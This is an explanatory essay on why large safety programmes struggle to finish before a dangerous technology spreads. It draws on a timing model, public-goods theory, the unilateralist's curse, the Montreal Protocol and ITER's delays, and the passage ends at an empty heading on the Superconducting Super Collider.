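# Coordination problems in large safety projects: why they are hard to finish before dangerous technology spreads

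## What is a civilisation-scale safety programme, and what is it racing against?

A civilisation-scale safety programme is an expensive technical effort by many actors, lasting years or decades, to make a dangerous technology safe or to protect people against it. The term can also cover natural hazards, so examples range from asteroid defence to plans for an AI system whose builders could prove mathematically that it stays within set limits. If other people are already developing the dangerous technology, the programme has to finish, and the world has to adopt its results, before someone builds a dangerous version without adequate precautions. Meeting that deadline depends on more than the programme's budget.

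### One builder or many

Asteroid defence needs only one builder. Writing in *Resources* after the 2007 Bali climate conference, the economist Scott Barrett imagined a massive asteroid due to strike the Earth in 25 years. He argued that a single country would have enough reason to pay for the deflection by itself, and that the only real limit would be whether the engineering worked.

NASA has since shown that one agency can move an asteroid. In September 2022 it deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 170-metre asteroid that circles a larger one, Didymos. The crash shortened Dimorphos's twelve-hour orbit by 33 minutes. O'Neill (2026), in *NASA’s DART mission changed orbit of asteroid Didymos around sun*, reports that it also changed the pair's speed round the Sun by about 11.7 micrometres a second. Over enough years a change that small can turn a hit into a miss, so the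 method depends on finding the asteroid early. The European Space Agency's Hera probe is now inspecting the crash site from about 25 kilometres away, according to ABC News' *Europe's Hera spacecraft begins close inspections of asteroid rammed by NASA* (2026), and its findings will help whoever builds the next deflector.

A worldwide standard for safe AI has to reach nearly everyone able to build powerful systems. Even if the standard reliably prevented disasters when followed, a country that followed it fully would still be in danger from a developer abroad who ignored it. Many developers may also have to hold back while the method is being developed. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie estimated that one such plan, the Open Agency Architecture, would require the major AI companies to stop developing larger models for at least a year.

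### Who is involved

The members of a programme do its work and accept its rules. Its funders pay for it and may have no other role. A rival is a developer or state that competes with the members and may use the programme's results to get ahead. A careless developer is one who would build the dangerous technology without adequate precautions, because they are in a hurry, doubt the risk or don't care about it. Everybody else is a bystander, who doesn't help build the technology but is equally exposed to the danger.

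One organisation can hold several of these roles. An AI company that lends researchers to a joint safety project while competing with the other members for customers is both a member and a rival. A rival isn't necessarily careless, since a government that wants to be first may still test its technology thoroughly. Some careless developers may also have no interest in beating anyone.

Developers leave out precautions partly because of the safety cost, which is the extra money, time or lost performance involved in building a system safely. Writers on AI often call this the alignment tax. In the Alignment Forum entry *Alignment Tax*, markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. If the tax is zero, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to build the unsafe one. At the maximum, safety destroys all the performance, so developers must choose between an unsafe system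 and no system. markovial and Dakara expect the actual tax to fall somewhere in between. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose analysis the entry summarises, distinguishes being willing to pay the tax from doing research to reduce it. A technical programme for safe AI is mostly an attempt to reduce the tax, and it still relies on developers to accept what remains.

### The timing condition

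A programme is in time if

N + A < T + W − H

with every term in years, counting from today. This is only a bookkeeping device. It comes from no published model, and it predicts nothing until someone supplies the numbers.

N is the time the programme needs to finish. Funders have most influence over N, though less than they might hope. In *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, van Merwijk (2022) imagined a crash programme with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists, begun only when the danger was close. He doubted that even 40 such people, highly motivated and well financed, could solve the problem within a few years from where the field then stood. The field had no agreed roadmap, and he suspected that conceptual work is hard to divide among many people.

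A is the time from the finished result until everyone who could do harm has adopted it. It needs its own term because a solution protects nobody until it is used. In software security, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) treats a patch as protection only once engineers have validated it, rolled it out and got users to adopt it. A is longer when a safety measure makes products slower or worse, because developers put off adopting it.

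On the other side, T is the time until the first careless developer could build the dangerous technology without the programme's results. T already allows for whatever that developer learns from ordinary competitors. W is the delay that developers agree to and actually keep. A promise that a signatory quietly breaks after a year adds only one year to W. A pause among careful developers adds little if the careless one continues at full speed.

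H is the time that careless developers save by using the programme's intermediate results, meaning any method, tool, dataset, material or finding that the programme produces before it is finished. It has a minus sign because a large programme produces useful results for years before it protects anyone, and some of them may also help people build the dangerous technology.

The condition is strict in two ways. It requires adoption by everyone who could do harm, although adoption by most of them would lower the risk. It also sets the deadline at the date when a careless developer *could* build the technology, which may come before one does. A programme that fails the condition is late but may still be worth having.

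### A worked example

Suppose a programme needs six years to finish and one more for adoption. The first careless developer is four years away, and developers will keep an agreement to delay by two years. Leaked or published intermediate results will save careless developers one year. The programme needs 6 + 1 = 7 years and has 4 + 2 − 1 = 5.

| Case | N | A | T | W | H | Years needed | Years available | In time? |
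|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | No |
| More money | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | No |
| Longer delay | 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| Longer delay, more members | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 7 | No |

If more money cuts N from six years to five, the programme still finishes late. Funding alone would be enough only if it brought N below four years. An agreement that raises W from two years to five would let the programme finish in time even with N at six, but with only a year to spare.

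The last row shows how the terms interact. The natural way to get a longer delay is to bring in more of the developers who would otherwise press ahead. But each new member has to agree on the design and the division of work, which can add to N, and gets access to the intermediate results, which can add to H. If N and H each grow by a year, the programme that was a year early is a year late. However, members are presumably quicker than outsiders to adopt what they helped to build, which would shorten A. Which effect is larger will differ from one programme to the next.

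Most of this does not apply to the asteroid. Orbital mechanics determines its arrival date, so no agreement can postpone it (W = 0) and nobody can hasten it by reading the deflection team's papers (H = 0). Nobody has to adopt anything either. The condition reduces to N < T, and money and early detection directly affect those two terms.

Published models go further than this kind of accounting, because they contain equations for how one quantity drives another. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading and a following AI power. The follower advances by its own research, at a speed a, and by absorbing what the leader has found, which closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap G each month. The lead, the time by which one developer is ahead of the next, is then something other than the time the leader can afford to stop. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

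(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, which is longer than the lead itself, because there is less and less left to copy as the gap closes. Gan borrows a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and works backwards: about 80 per cent of the follower's progress must be coming from the leader. Nobody has measured that share. If it is anywhere near right, though, restraint by a leader also slows a careless follower who has signed nothing, and W can be larger than the list of signatories would suggest.

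### Why the least careful developer sets the date

T is the earliest year in which a careless developer could build the dangerous technology. Suppose five developers could build it in years 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and only those of years 4 and 9 are careless. Then T is 4, even though most of the developers are careful. Making the other three more careful wouldn't change T, but persuading the year-4 developer to be careful would move it to 9. The year-9 developer may be the most reckless of all, but doesn't affect T while the year-4 developer remains careless, because carelessness matters only once a developer is able to build.

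The number of people who are able tends to grow, which is what "spread" means here. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect is that a given level of AI performance takes less and less investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields more performance, which tends to keep the largest spenders in front. Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first among a few rich developers and reach others later. If those few are careful, T comes when the first careless developer catches up, and their lead over that developer is the time available for preparing defences. Spread also lengthens A, because a late standard has to reach more people.

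Eliezer Yudkowsky's June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* is an early and very bleak statement of the same deadline. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He thought that if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. In the terms used here, W is finite. The two years and the five developers are his guesses, but the argument depends only on the number of developers with this ability rising over time.

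Numbers matter even when every developer means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take some step alone, and each takes it only if it looks good for the world. Their estimates are right on average but contain random errors. If the step is in fact harmful and each member has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one of k members goes ahead is

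1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If the true value of the step is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then p, the chance that any one member acts, is about 16 per cent. The chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent with four members and about 97 per cent with twenty. The average of the group's estimates would become more accurate as the group grew, but each member acts on their own estimate. The most optimistic member therefore decides the outcome, and that member's estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

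*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* offers a sound reply to this, though one that fits a technology race badly. A developer's choice makes a difference only if nobody else has acted, and in that case all the others must have considered the question and decided against acting. A developer who reasons this way will treat their inaction as evidence and hold back. Bostrom and his co-authors had already worked out how much caution this requires. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, whereas each of two should wait for an estimate above 0.54 and each of four for one above 1. In a technology race, however, a developer who sees that nobody has yet built the technology cannot tell whether the others judged it too dangerous or have not managed to build it. In the second case, their inaction is no evidence that it is dangerous.

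It also assumes that everyone is trying to do what is best for the world. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, said in July 2025 that too many AI developers want to race (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). He rejects the common view that they would all like to slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, better reasoning about the risk will not change T much, because these developers are not making a mistake that argument could correct. Until something else restrains them, T is the date when they become able to build.

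## Why is coordination harder than funding?

Money mostly affects how long a safety programme takes to finish. But how long developers hold back and how soon everyone adopts the result depend on people who don't work for the funder. The economic theory of public goods helps explain why this dependence matters so much.

Protection from a dangerous technology is a global public good, because it benefits every country, including those that did nothing to provide it. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride, taking the benefit and leaving the cost to others. A state can overcome free riding among its citizens by taxing them, and sometimes by conscripting them. No world government can do the same to countries, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), so countries have to supply global public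 goods voluntarily. Companies are in a similar position. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that an AI company bears the cost of its own safety measures but cannot capture all of the benefit.

### How separate efforts combine

The damage that free riding does depends on how individual efforts add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules. If x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n participants and X is the amount of the good that everyone receives, the rules are:

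| Kind of good | Amount supplied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Discovering how to make a polio vaccine |
| Sum | X = x₁ + … + xₙ | Cutting emissions of gases that destroy ozone |
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Preventing resistance to antibiotics |

The March of Dimes, a private American charity, paid for the research behind both polio vaccines, and the whole world used them. Protecting the ozone layer depends only on total emissions, so a tonne cut in any country helps equally. Antibiotic resistance can develop wherever doctors prescribe antibiotics badly, and the resistant bacteria then spread to other countries. Barrett found the lack of action on resistance striking because existing methods could stop it, yet countries were doing very little.

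Suppose four participants contribute 10, 6, 5 and 1. The result is 10 under the best-shot rule, 22 under the sum rule and 1 under the weakest-link rule. If the largest contributor doubles its effort, the results become 20, 32 and 1. If the smallest contributor instead goes from 1 to 3, they become 10, 24 and 3. The first change takes five times as much effort as the second but does not improve a weakest-link good.

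Many real cases fall between these rules. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the earlier paper, Hirshleifer (1985) ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Equal weights produce the sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution produces the weakest-link rule. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) argue that milder "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods are common across borders.

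Hirshleifer mainly found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less, and best-shot goods more, than goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. When the smallest effort sets the total, nobody can rely on others to make up for doing less, whereas with a best-shot good everyone can wait for someone else to do the work. Hirshleifer's finding seems to contradict the idea that weakest-link goods are the hard ones.

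The 1985 correction shows that this result depends on the less keen contributor. When two people supply a weakest-link good, neither has a reason to contribute more than the other, so both give the most that the less keen one would ever want to give. Two keen people do well, but if one of them wants to give nothing, none of the good is supplied, however keen the other is. A group with a shared aim can therefore supply a weakest-link good fairly easily, but a single indifferent member, such as a careless developer, makes it very hard.

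Not knowing how much effort is enough makes coordination harder. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) ran experiments in which a group had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it lay. The uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, because the others could not make up for one person's low contribution. Developers of a new technology are usually at least as unsure as those subjects about how much caution is enough.

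### Research, payment and restraint

A safety programme mixes all three kinds of good. Its research is close to best-shot, since one team's working method is enough for everyone. According to Barrett, a country has reason to fund such a project alone if it would gain more than the project costs. Suppose three countries would gain $80 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion. The first has reason to pay for a $60 billion project by itself, but no country would pay for a $100 billion project alone, even though together they would gain $130 billion. Barrett expected countries to supply many goods of this second sort too, once they had agreed how to split the cost, and he gave the European physics laboratory CERN as an example.

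Rivals may even share some of the research. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by AI scientists from many countries, certain safety advances offer little competitive edge, like the aviation safety information on which Boeing and Airbus collaborate. But a great power that funds the work alone also makes the decisions alone. Blomquist and colleagues warn that it may set standards that mainly serve its own interests, and that uncoordinated decisions by such powers can intensify a race.

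The programme's funding depends only on the total that countries contribute. If each extra $1 billion brings ten countries $300 million in benefits each, the world gains $3 billion, but a country that pays the billion itself loses $700 million, so none volunteers. Countries have partly solved this problem by fixing shares in advance, as they do for United Nations peacekeeping. A country that owes two years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, and 30 states had lost theirs in May 1999. The United States withheld money for years and got its peacekeeping share reduced from just over 30 per cent to just over 28. Such shortfalls can always be made up with another country's dollars.

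Nobody can hold back on another developer's behalf, or adopt a safety standard for them. If each of ten developers independently holds back with probability 0.95, the chance that all ten do is

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

and with twenty developers it is 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36. To give ten developers a 95 per cent chance of holding back together, each would have to be about 99.5 per cent reliable.

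Average reliability doesn't show which developer is least reliable. If nine developers are 99.9 per cent reliable and a tenth is 60 per cent reliable, all ten hold back about 59 per cent of the time, almost the same as before. However much a funder spent on making the nine perfectly reliable, that figure would rise by less than one percentage point. Raising the tenth to 90 per cent would lift it to 89 per cent.

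Restraint also has to last. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, notes that safety cooperation takes years or decades, while political cycles are much shorter. Its example is a 2023 US executive order requiring companies that built powerful models to share safety details with the government, which was revoked after a change of administration. If each developer has a 95 per cent chance of holding back in a given year, the chance that ten developers all hold back for five years is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8 per cent.

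These figures assume that developers choose independently, but real developers watch the same news and one another. Suppose conditions are calm with probability 0.9 and tense otherwise, and each developer holds back with probability 0.99 when conditions are calm and 0.59 when they are tense. Each developer is still 95 per cent reliable on average, but all ten now hold back about 81 per cent of the time. If all ten always made the same choice, the figure would be 95 per cent. The drawback is that failures cluster. In tense conditions, about four of the ten give up restraint at once, which would be much harder to contain than a single breach.

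Competition can have the opposite effect. If one developer's restraint makes it more rewarding for another to press ahead, their failures to hold back coincide less often, and the chance that all ten hold back can fall as low as 50 per cent. An agreement of the form "we will wait as long as you do" is meant to make each developer's restraint a reason for the others to wait.

Some countries' absence matters less than others'. Anomaly (2009) points out in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book on global public goods, that the world could limit climate change without Monaco. An agreement on a dangerous technology could similarly do without countries that cannot build it, but there are fewer such countries as the technology spreads.

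### Good intentions and the unilateralist's curse

Developers who all want the best for the world can still fail to hold back, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and give the hydrogen bomb as a historical case. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

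The curse also works in reverse, which matters for treaties. If a plan needs everybody's consent, the most pessimistic member can block it even when it is good. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so four governments as prone to error as the four in the earlier example would block a helpful treaty about half the time. A safety programme can suffer from both problems at once, if an optimist releases the technology while a pessimist blocks the agreement that would have restrained the optimist.

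Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by accepting a majority vote. In their model, even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, does almost as well as a sophisticated statistical correction. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974 when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced safety guidelines.

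The same paper describes a harder case, in which four countries agree to be bound by a vote on whether to cool the planet artificially, and a fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Deference corrects honest mistakes only among those who defer, so it has to be enforced on the fifth country, like any other restraint.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues in reply that lone dissenters have often been right, such as Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and that society already discourages them heavily. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, though they suspect that people remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. The critique also argues that in fields such as weapons technology everyone understands the danger, so well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor.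 That seems right when the danger is agreed on, but it is less convincing for a technology whose builders still disagree about how dangerous it is, because the curse arises from that kind of disagreement.

### Agreements that need enforcing and agreements that sustain themselves

AI researchers largely accept that competition undermines precautions. A survey of their papers, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), found that they disagree mainly about whether cooperation between developers and states can be made credible and enforceable. Barrett's work on treaties suggests that the answer depends on the kind of agreement.

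Some agreements require each party to act against its own interest. Two countries on a polluted lake may both prefer a clean lake to a dirty one, but each would most like to keep polluting while the other cleans up. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. To sustain such an agreement, the parties need a punishment that is severe enough to deter cheating and that a potential cheat believes they would carry out. These requirements conflict because severe punishments usually hurt the punisher too. The threat to resume polluting can work between two countries, but it is weaker among many. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, other countries went ahead with their cuts, so it lost little by staying out.

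Other agreements hold without the threat of punishment. Once a country's neighbours all drive on the right, it has a strong reason to do the same, which is why Sweden changed sides in 1967. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* calls an agreement "self-enforcing" if no member has an incentive to leave, even though no outside body compels them to stay.

In a 2016 talk, Barrett called the international system "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination". He meant "coordination" in a narrow sense, for cases like choosing which side of the road to drive on, where everyone wants to do what the others do. In everyday speech, the word covers any attempt to get many parties to act together, including attempts that need enforcement. Barrett's *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* also distinguishes two reasons a country may fail to act. The country may be tempted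 to free-ride, or it may be willing to act but unsure that others will, and reassurance solves only the second problem.

Negotiators can sometimes make an agreement easier to enforce by changing what it requires. From the 1920s, they tried to limit the amount of oil that tankers released at sea when flushing out ballast water, but nobody could monitor compliance. In the 1970s, they instead required tankers to carry ballast in separate tanks, which port officials could see. Ports turned away ships without them, and each port that did this gave shipowners another reason to convert. By November 2003, the agreement covered almost 97 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage.

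### How the Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is Barrett's main example of such a conversion. By 1999, its parties had to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer. Every country would have liked the others to make these cuts while it kept some CFCs for itself. But the treaty also banned parties from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-parties.

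In a made-up example of how the ban works, one country is deciding whether to join, and there are twenty others. Staying out saves it 10 in costs. Either way, it loses 1 in trade for each country on the opposite side of the ban.

| Others already in | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 + 15 = 25 | 5 | Stay out |
| 15 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 15 | Either |
| 18 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 18 | Join |
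| 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 20 | Join |

The treaty unravels if fewer than fifteen countries join, but above that number every country wants to be in. To protect early joiners, the drafters of the Montreal Protocol provided that it would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The threat to restrict trade was also credible, because members had their own reasons to impose a ban. Without one, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

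The record fits this account. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite work by Wagner showing that when some countries adopted the treaty early, its trade restriction led others to adopt it too. Parties later strengthened the treaty, and by 2006 it was eliminating almost 100 chemicals.

It also helped that CFCs, unlike fossil fuels, had inexpensive substitutes, and Anomaly objects that Barrett's explanation is incomplete without this. Official American estimates support Anomaly, since they imply that the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if it had made the cuts alone. This explains why some rich countries had begun restricting CFCs before there was a treaty. It explains less well why countries with much less to gain joined. For them, the trade ban and, later, money look more important.

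Other cases can lack both conditions. If the saving from staying out in the table rises to 25, joining costs 25 and staying out costs 20 even when all twenty others have joined, so there is no tipping point. Members of the Atlantic tuna treaty imposed trade penalties, but these have failed for a related reason. The treaty had only about 35 members, and a fishing nation could sell its catch elsewhere or at home.

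Countries targeted by trade restrictions can also retaliate with tariffs of their own. Barrett and Dannenberg show that when outsiders may do this, tying trade to a public good is at best a gamble on enough countries joining. In their laboratory games, players tried the link more often when they could impose it on their own than when they first needed a majority, but they succeeded less and did worse overall. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that strong trade restrictions may lack legitimacy as well as credibility.

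A treaty on dangerous AI would need a penalty for non-members that outweighs what they gain by continuing development. Losing access to a market might be enough to deter a small developer that depends on foreign customers. A state that expects the winner to dominate the world economy has much more to gain by staying out, so the same penalty might not deter it.

### What money can buy

Money helps coordination most when it makes the safe choice cheap. A subsidy can cover the cost of safety, or research can reduce it, as it did by developing substitutes for CFCs. But even a free safety measure still has to reach its users, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that developing better risk management tools does little by itself to promote the adoption of good practice.

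Paying reluctant parties directly can work too. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. Their fund had raised $1.6 billion by 2006, and non-payment had not been a substantial problem. In the numerical example where staying out saves 25, a payment of slightly more than 5 would bring in the last country, which turns the coordination problem into a small funding problem.

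Payments also work well with penalties. In the model in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, the best policy uses rewards while few parties cooperate and switches to penalties once many do. However, states find it very hard to penalize one another. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes relying on payments alone, with refunds that give countries a reason to join, comply and stay.

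The Montreal payments worked because the countries differed. Rich countries stood to gain more from protecting the ozone layer, partly because depletion is greatest near the poles, so they could compensate poorer ones and still benefit overall. If all 21 countries in the example were identical and each demanded 5 to join, nobody would be left to pay. Leading AI developers resemble these identical countries. Each would want compensation for slowing down, and any developer that paid it would be funding a competitor.

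Paying for cooperation can also become very expensive. When a plan needs every participant, the last one to sign can demand almost everything the plan is worth to the others. A standing offer to pay developers not to build something gives newcomers a reason to become able to build it. Some participants expect being first to be worth more than any compensation the others could offer. A few cannot do their part however much they are paid. Barrett noted in Resources in the 2000s that polio survived in trouble spots such as the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, where the obstacle was a lack of effective government.

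Finally, a funder has to be able to check that it got what it paid for. *The AI Risk Spectrum* suggests that countries might sign safety agreements and secretly continue through classified programmes or private companies. A fund can inspect a ballast tank it paid for, but checking that a laboratory isn't training a model is harder, much like checking that a tanker isn't discharging oil in mid-ocean.

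## Why do some large joint programmes finish and others stall?

The time a safety programme needs, N in the timing condition, starts as an estimate, and estimates for large projects are usually too low. The fullest evidence comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher who studies megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more. In 2002 he and two colleagues published results for 258 transport projects. He has since built a database of more than 16,000 projects, comparing what their backers promised with what happened. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of Flyvbjerg's 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, says the database covers more than 20 fields and 136 countries and goes back to 1910. Gardner gives a figure of more than 160 countries in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023).

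### How often large projects go to plan

In a summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and Gardner report that nearly 48 per cent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 per cent finish on budget and on time, and 0.5 per cent also deliver the expected benefits. So more than four in five of the projects that kept to their budgets were late. A funder who sees that spending is under control therefore still knows little about when the project will finish, which is what matters when it has to finish before a dangerous technology spreads.

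Some projects also do much worse than average. The mean cost overrun is 62 per cent, but 18 per cent of IT projects overrun by more than half, and among those the average is 447 per cent. Delays can be just as damaging. Flyvbjerg reported in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that dams took on average 45 per cent longer than planned. If the six-year programme in the earlier worked example slipped by the same proportion, it would take 8.7 years, which is too long even for the agreement that gave it a year to spare.

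Some of the causes Flyvbjerg lists are ordinary management problems. Leaders lack experience with the kind of project they are running and leave before it ends, goals change, and budgets include too little for surprises. Planners also tend to think their project is unique, so they don't learn from similar ones.

Projects can also stall because of how they win approval. Suppose one project would cost $8 billion and its backers say so, while another would cost $12 billion but its backers say $6 billion. A government choosing on cost picks the second, and pays $4 billion more than the first would have cost. Flyvbjerg calls this the "survival of the unfittest". He quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, who said the tactic is to "start digging a hole and make it so big" that the money has to be found.

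The economist Albert Hirschman argued that underestimating a project's difficulties can be useful, because people who knew the real difficulties would never begin, and once they have begun they turn out to be more inventive than they expected. Flyvbjerg replies that Hirschman studied only 11 projects, and that planners tend to exaggerate benefits as well as understate costs, so both errors make a project look better than it is. Hirschman's argument is also weaker for a programme with a deadline, because solutions found after the deadline come too late to help.

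This may apply only partly to research. Most projects in the database are construction and IT projects, whose builders usually know that the thing can be built. The figures therefore measure how wrong the forecasts were, and are little help in estimating the chance that a research programme will succeed. Forecasts are probably no better when nobody knows the method. A project that overruns can still produce a good result. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope went 450 per cent over budget and works well. However, the members of a safety programme may not be able to wait for results as astronomers could.

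### How each partner adds delay

A project with n partners has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two partners have one relationship to manage, seven have 21 and twenty have 190. Technical interfaces multiply this fast only if every partner's part has to fit every other partner's. A central office that controls the design can reduce the links to n, one for each partner, if it has the authority to settle disputes.

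Waiting for parts adds delay even when all the interfaces work. Assembly follows the weakest-link rule, because it can't finish until the last essential part arrives. Suppose each partner is late by a random amount that averages one year, with short delays common and long ones rare (an exponential distribution). The last of n parts is then late by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

years on average. That is one year for a single supplier, about 2.6 years for seven and about 3.6 for twenty. No partner has become less punctual. Having more of them just makes a long delay somewhere more likely.

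Governments make joint programmes harder to finish by insisting that their own factories and laboratories get work in return for their money. The partners may then divide a component among several countries when one experienced supplier would be quicker. A fifteen-year programme also has to survive fifteen budget votes in each country that funds it annually. Where major decisions need unanimity, the programme can move only as fast as its most reluctant partner allows, which is the veto problem that Bostrom and colleagues described.

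### ITER, a programme built from national contributions

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its central device, a tokamak, uses magnets to hold very hot gas in a ring-shaped chamber, where light atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. The goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for 400 seconds at a time. The idea dates from 1985, and the ITER Agreement came into force in October 2007 with seven members: the European Union (through its nuclear body, Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States.

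Europe contributes 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the other six members contribute 9.1 per cent each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. About nine-tenths of this comes as finished components, systems and buildings instead of cash. Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that supplies Europe's share, describes the system in its *Final Accounts 2025* (2026). The members agree a value for each package of work in advance. When the central organisation has verified a milestone, it credits the member with the corresponding part of that value, whatever the member spent.

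This arrangement has an advantage, because a member whose factory overspends pays for the overrun itself. It also lets every member learn how to build fusion equipment, which is largely why they joined. But the director in France cannot move money from a component that is going well to one that is going badly. Dividing the work also creates many interfaces between parts made by different members. ITER assembles its ring from nine modules, each of which combines a wedge of the vessel made in Korea or Europe, two magnet coils made in Europe or Japan, and a thermal shield made in Korea.

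When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the machine to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2016. By November 2018 the project was 15 years late and its construction costs were 82 per cent above the 2010 estimate, as Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (2018) reported. The latest schedule, which ITER (2024) set out at a press conference, compares with the previous one like this:

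| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for the main goal | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year slip in the top row overstates the delay. The 2025 event would have been a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine, whereas the 2034 start is supposed to begin 27 months of research. The main experiments have slipped four years from a plan that was already very late.

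ITER blamed the pandemic, components that were harder to make than expected, faults that needed repair, and over-optimistic planning. Alain Becoulet, a senior scientist at the organisation, also listed late deliveries and problems with the regulator in his slides. Projects run by a single country can have the same problems, but ITER's international structure made them more expensive because a fault in one country's component could stop work on everyone else's. In 2023 engineers had to lift out an installed module to repair it.

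According to ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*, the project's total cost is hard to estimate because most members don't have to publish what their components cost. The document puts the extra cost to the central organisation at €5 billion, a figure the members were still reviewing. Europe does publish its figures, and the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the estimated cost of Europe's part had risen from €21.2 billion to €25.8 billion in a year, mainly because of the new schedule.

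The EU sets its contribution in its annual budget, and it cut the agency's allocation for 2021 to 2027 by €1.05 billion, or 18.9 per cent. But a shortage of money was not always the obstacle. In 2023 the agency committed only 70 per cent of the funds available for new commitments, though the figure rose to 91 per cent in 2024.

The members have also been slow to commit to the new plan. In June 2024 the ITER Council, on which all seven sit, accepted it as a working reference but did not formally approve it. The plan runs to 2059, but the agreement expires in 2042 and the Council can extend it by only ten years, so the agreement would end at least seven years before the plan does. A French decree also requires the reactor to be in operation before April 2037, which leaves about three years to spare if ITER keeps to 2034. The auditors, who give 2035 as the start of research, count both the agreement's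 expiry and the decree's deadline as legal risks.

ITER is nevertheless making progress. Its engineers installed the sixth of nine tokamak modules in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh on 25 and 26 November. The last two are expected by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). This progress followed a reorganisation and a more realistic plan, so bad management probably caused part of the earlier trouble, and better managers could fix that without changing the treaty.

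The partnership has also been durable. Shared control slows a project, but it also makes it hard for any one member to end it. The United States left in the late 1990s and came back in 2003. Russia still takes part despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

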